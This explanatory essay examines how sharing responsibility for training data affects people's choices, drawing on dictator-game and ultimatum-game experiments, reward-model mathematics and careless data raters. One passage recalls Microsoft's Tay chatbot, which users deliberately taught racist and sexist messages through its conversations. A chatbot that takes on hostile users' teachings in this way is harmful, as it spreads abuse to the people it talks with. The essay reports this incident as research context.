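Suppose a voter would gain 10 euros if the selfish side won, but gets satisfaction worth 10 cents from voting for the ethical side. If the vote has a one-in-five chance of deciding the result, voting selfishly is worth 2 euros on average, so the voter votes selfishly. If the chance is one in a thousand, it is worth only 1 cent, so the voter votes ethically. Feddersen and colleagues add that as the chance of deciding the result falls, the people who still vote are increasingly those who get a lot of satisfaction from voting ethically. This second effect could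 not arise in the AI experiment, because dictators could not abstain.

The main difference is that a voter gets the selfish gain only by changing the result, so the gain shrinks with the voter's influence. A dictator in No Pivotality has less influence over the algorithm but still gets the whole direct gain from choosing X. If the 30 games had paid nothing and served only as training data, the gain from X would have shrunk to about a hundredth, while any satisfaction from choosing Y could have stayed the same. Dictators with 1% of the data might then have chosen less selfishly than those with all of it, by the reasoning of Feddersen and colleagues.

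## What does the result imply for AI trained on human feedback?

### From people's choices to a model's answers

When 100 people disagree about a game, a random forest trained on their choices tends to return the majority choice rather than reproduce the share of selfish choices. If the share choosing X over Y rises from 30% to 45%, the algorithm still chooses Y, but if it then rises to 60%, the algorithm chooses X for every pair it decides for.

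Going by the estimated preferences, the majority switches from Y in Full Pivotality to X in No Pivotality only in the two conflict games where the typical dictator's preference flips. An algorithm that learned from many such dictators would therefore change its answer in those two games, where receivers would lose 3.80 or 3.60 euros each time, and keep the same answer in the other 16. Across the games where Y gives the larger total, X choices rise from 48.6% in Full Pivotality to 63.9% in No Pivotality. That rise would reverse the algorithm's answer if these were all a single game, but an average near 50% can include games where the share of X choices is far from 50%.

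This is only an illustration. Klockmann and colleagues do not report in their 2022 working paper how often the algorithm chose X in period 31 in each treatment. In the abstract of their 2025 article, they write that the diffusion of responsibility led to "algorithmic models favoring selfish decisions". The working paper's accuracy test allows a rough check, because the error rates for choices kept out of the training data imply how often the algorithm predicted X.

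| Treatment | Choices to predict | Algorithm predicted X | Dictators had chosen X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pivotality | 204 | 68% | 70% |
| No Pivotality | 174 | 75% | 80% |
| Shared Pivotality | 204 | 75% | 81% |
| Full Pivotality-Others | 180 | 70% | 77% |

Between Full Pivotality and No Pivotality, the predictions moved in the same direction as the choices, but by 7 points instead of 10. So there is no sign that training amplified the selfishness, and with so few games, even the 7-point difference could be chance.

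Period 31 itself could hardly have revealed a difference. Three of its six possible games offer no reason to choose Y, and in the other three Y costs the dictator 320 points to give the receiver 220. For a dictator who puts weight w on the receiver's payoff, X beats Y by

320 × (1 − w) − 220 × w = 320 − 540w

so Y wins only if w is above 0.59. The highest estimate in any treatment was 0.39. (The formula assumes that the same person is ahead under both options, but the estimates favour X even where the order changes.) The typical dictator would therefore have wanted X in all six games, whichever treatment they were in.

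The pooled algorithm's training data is another gap between the experiment and the worry about selfish models. The 99 earlier dictators whose data went into the algorithm had heard that their choices would affect future participants through an AI. This suggests they came from the companion experiment, where each dictator alone trained the algorithm for their own pair. If so, the pooled algorithm learned almost entirely from people who did not think they were supplying just 1% of the data.

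Training on human feedback, in its standard form, doesn't use a majority vote. Developers first fit a reward model, which scores answers so that the scores match how often raters prefer one answer to another:

share preferring A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

This has the same form as the formula for dictators' choices between X and Y. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often, the best compromise between score and penalty is

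odds that the chatbot gives A = (odds that a rater prefers A)^(1/k)

where k is the weight of the penalty. With k = 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split. With k = 0.1, an answer that 48.6% of raters prefer becomes 36% of the chatbot's output, and an answer that 63.9% prefer becomes 99.7%. A moderate change among raters can therefore change a chatbot drastically, provided that it happens near the halfway point and the penalty is weak.

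### What can a rater gain?

It is less clear that raters would change their behavior as the dictators did. Dictators in the conflict games earned more by choosing X, but someone who compares two chatbot answers normally earns the same whichever one they prefer, so the temptation that the experiment studied is mostly absent. Raters also usually don't know what share of the data they supply.

Careless rating is the closer analogue to selfish training in the experiment, because raters can still save time and effort. A careless rater saves as much time in a team of a thousand as alone, but has far less effect on the model. Suppose checking the facts in a long answer takes five minutes, and a rater would give up an hour to get the model right. The rater will check if their rating alone decides the outcome, but not if it has a one in a hundred chance of deciding it, because the check is then worth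 only 36 seconds of their time.

A rater who cares about consequences could become careless just by recognizing how little influence they have, even if they feel no less responsible. This makes the case closer to the experiment with mice than to the one with the algorithm. Dictators who supplied 1% of the data still had a receiver who lost money directly, while the rater has only the effect on the model to consider. Supplying a small share of the data could therefore affect raters more than dictators, unless checks by the employer or pride in the work keep them careful.

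Careless raters who click at random pull preferences towards 50%, which makes the reward model's scores less distinct without favouring any particular answer. Carelessness creates a bias when raters share a habit, such as picking whichever answer is longer.

Studies of data work show that employers cannot assume that people will rate carefully. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project in which researchers asked people to label toxic language. The researchers paid well above the minimum and explained the purpose of the work, but still expected some people to give whatever answers seemed wanted, as quickly as possible. In *Making Data Work Count* (2023), workers describe the strain of production targets, since a person who repeats the same task for long periods cannot keep up the pace of the first hour.

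However, fatigue may not be the main cause of shortcuts. *Cascading Biases* (2022) looked for signs of low effort, such as working unusually fast, among people who wrote questions about texts. These signs did not correlate significantly with the difficulty of the text or with how many items a person had already completed.

Working with others can also improve the data. Raters who met every week for the project in *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) found the discussions helpful, and one said that hearing colleagues' approaches helped with comments that were hard to label. *Making Data Work Count* describes a project on shops without tills, where three or four workers together checked the shopping of an adult whose three children had raced through the aisles grabbing products. These accounts don't measure effort, but they describe a kind of collaboration that was missing from the pivotality experiment,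 where the people who shared an algorithm never met or spoke.

### Where the fit is better

The experiment is a better model of systems that learn from what people do for their own benefit. Klockmann and colleagues mention financial firms that use the knowledge of human advisers to produce automated advice, which affects how the gain is divided between the firm and the investor. An adviser might earn an extra 50 euros by recommending a fund that costs the client an extra 200. Both effects are immediate, and the recommendation becomes one of thousands of training examples, which puts the adviser in the position of a dictator in No Pivotality.

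The experiment leaves out the scale on which firms use AI trained on human feedback. In No Pivotality, the pooled algorithm made one decision for the dictator's pair. Suppose instead that 100 advisers train a system that advises 100,000 clients, and that each adviser's influence is proportional to their share of the data. If they contribute equally, each has 1% of the influence over the advice to every client, which adds up to the influence of deciding alone for 1,000 clients. It is an open question whether people would consider this total or still think of their influence as only 1%.

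People who supply only a small share of a model's training data can still care what it learns. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recall Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft had to close its account within 16 hours of launching it in 2016.

### People who know they are training an AI

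Treiman, Ho and Kool tested whether people would pay to teach an AI something better. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about the money from that round would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they find unfair.

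In the first experiment, 213 people recruited online each responded to 24 offers of 1 to 6 dollars out of 10. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. Treiman and colleagues told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected offers of 3 dollars or less significantly more often than the others (p = 0.01).

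They might have been training the AI to be a more generous opponent for themselves. The second experiment, with 335 people, therefore included a group whose AI would face only other participants. This group also rejected more unfair offers than people who were not training an AI (p < 0.001), and about as many as people who would face the AI themselves (p = 0.69).

The sacrifice was small because participants received only 5% of the amount from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting 3 dollars cost them 15 cents if that round came up. Treiman and colleagues accept that people might be less willing to pay at higher stakes. Rejecting a low offer also takes money from the proposer, so people can do it to punish as well as to teach fairness.

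Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments with the ultimatum game, which may include the two from 2023. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's announcement, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again tried to teach the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit. Those who had trained an AI kept up their changed behaviour when they returned for another session, even after learning that their responses would no longer train anything. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

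Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) made selfish training more attractive in a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* They told some participants that they would train an AI responder, which would later answer their own proposals or other people's. Accepting low offers earned participants money immediately and could teach the AI to accept low offers from them later. Across three experiments, participants still rejected unfair offers. The researchers take this as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation.

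The companion to the pivotality experiment had a less flattering result. Klockmann and colleagues divided 161 dictators into five groups, all of whom knew they were training an algorithm. Telling dictators that they were also training an algorithm for a future pair made no significant difference, even when the dictator and receiver each got an extra payment of half their counterpart's payoff from that algorithm.

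Dictators chose X less often when they might lose from it themselves. In one group, a random draw with even odds decided whether the dictator's extra payment would depend on the future dictator's payoff or on the future receiver's. These dictators chose X in 48.4% of the conflict games, compared with 73.0% when the extra payment always depended on the future dictator's payoff (p < 0.001).

Self-interest explains only part of the drop. With the draw, a dictator's expected earnings are in proportion to

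2 × dictator's payoff + ¼ × (dictator's payoff + receiver's payoff)

which gives the receiver's payoff a weight of 0.1. Someone who maximised this sum would choose X in 80% of all 30 games, but the dictators chose it in 58.7%. They also took longer, at 13.9 seconds per decision instead of 9.9. For anyone worried about careless raters, this may be the most useful number in the study, although the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

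In another group, the draw could swap the dictator's and receiver's own payoffs in period 31, with no future pair involved. These dictators chose X in 58.2% of the conflict games, not significantly less than the 66.0% in Full Pivotality (p = 0.182). The combination of a future pair and a personal risk seems to have had the strongest effect, but the difference between the two groups with a draw (p = 0.039) weakened or disappeared after corrections for multiple testing.

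None of this contradicts the pivotality result, because the experiments varied different things. Treiman and colleagues varied whether people knew they were training an AI. The companion experiment varied whom the algorithm would affect and whether it could hurt the dictator. In the pivotality experiment, everyone knew they were training an algorithm, and their choices depended on whether they trained it alone. People may take care over what an AI learns when they think of themselves as its teacher, but take less care when they hear they are one of a hundred.

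The ultimatum experiments also fit the suggestion that sole trainers are unusually considerate, rather than that shared trainers are unusually selfish. If people care more about fairness when they know they are training an AI, the dictators in Full Pivotality may have acted more fairly than they normally would.

### Remedies

Klockmann and colleagues propose several remedies, none of which the experiment tested. One is to make individual responsibility clear to the people who supply training data. Companies could remind employees that ethics matters in every decision, even one that an algorithm will later combine with many others, much as campaigners tell voters that every vote counts. Klockmann and colleagues also recommend building ethical principles into the software instead of relying on people's choices alone, and keeping humans involved to check models and flag harmful decisions.

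The companion experiment gives some reason to doubt that reminding people of the consequences is enough, since merely hearing about a future pair did not make dictators less selfish. Exposing people to the algorithm's decisions worked better, but a company can't easily give its loan officers an even chance of being the applicant.

Explicit rules would avoid the problem, since they do not depend on how considerate the contributors were. A rule to maximise the total would pick (560, 790) over (640, 410), whatever the training data looked like. In the period 31 games with a conflict of interest, however, the same rule picks X, while a rule that favours whoever has less could pick Y, so somebody has to choose between the rules. Klockmann and colleagues acknowledge that this would take a consensus. Treiman and colleagues point out that consensus is hard to reach, citing kidney allocation, where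 people disagree about how to weigh waiting time, age and urgency.

Human checks can have the same problem as training by many people, because when several reviewers examine the same model, each may rely on the others.

These proposals respond to what Klockmann and colleagues call a "challenging dilemma". Training with many people's data is more democratic, but having many participants may make each of them behave worse. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that a similar conflict is unavoidable in some formal procedures. They call someone responsible for an outcome if that person could at some point have prevented it, whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffuse when more than one person is responsible. When a US president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, since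 either could have made it law.

Naumov and Tao show that if people act in turn and can see all earlier moves, only an "elected dictatorship" rules out diffuse responsibility. In this arrangement, the group's moves eventually hand the whole decision to one person. With two people, one of them must have full control from the start.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to pooled training data, because contributors can't see each other's choices. Naumov and Tao note that it doesn't apply to a majority vote by paper ballot either. But in such a vote, no single voter could have guaranteed a different result whatever the others did, so by this definition nobody is responsible. Someone who supplies 1% of an algorithm's data is in much the same position.

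People who contribute to an AI's training might elect one person to be responsible for the data or the rules. Everyone would keep some say, and the person elected would have the sole control that was associated with more considerate choices in Full Pivotality. Dictators in Shared Pivotality were more selfish with just one other person involved, so even a small committee might lose this benefit, though electing one would be more natural.
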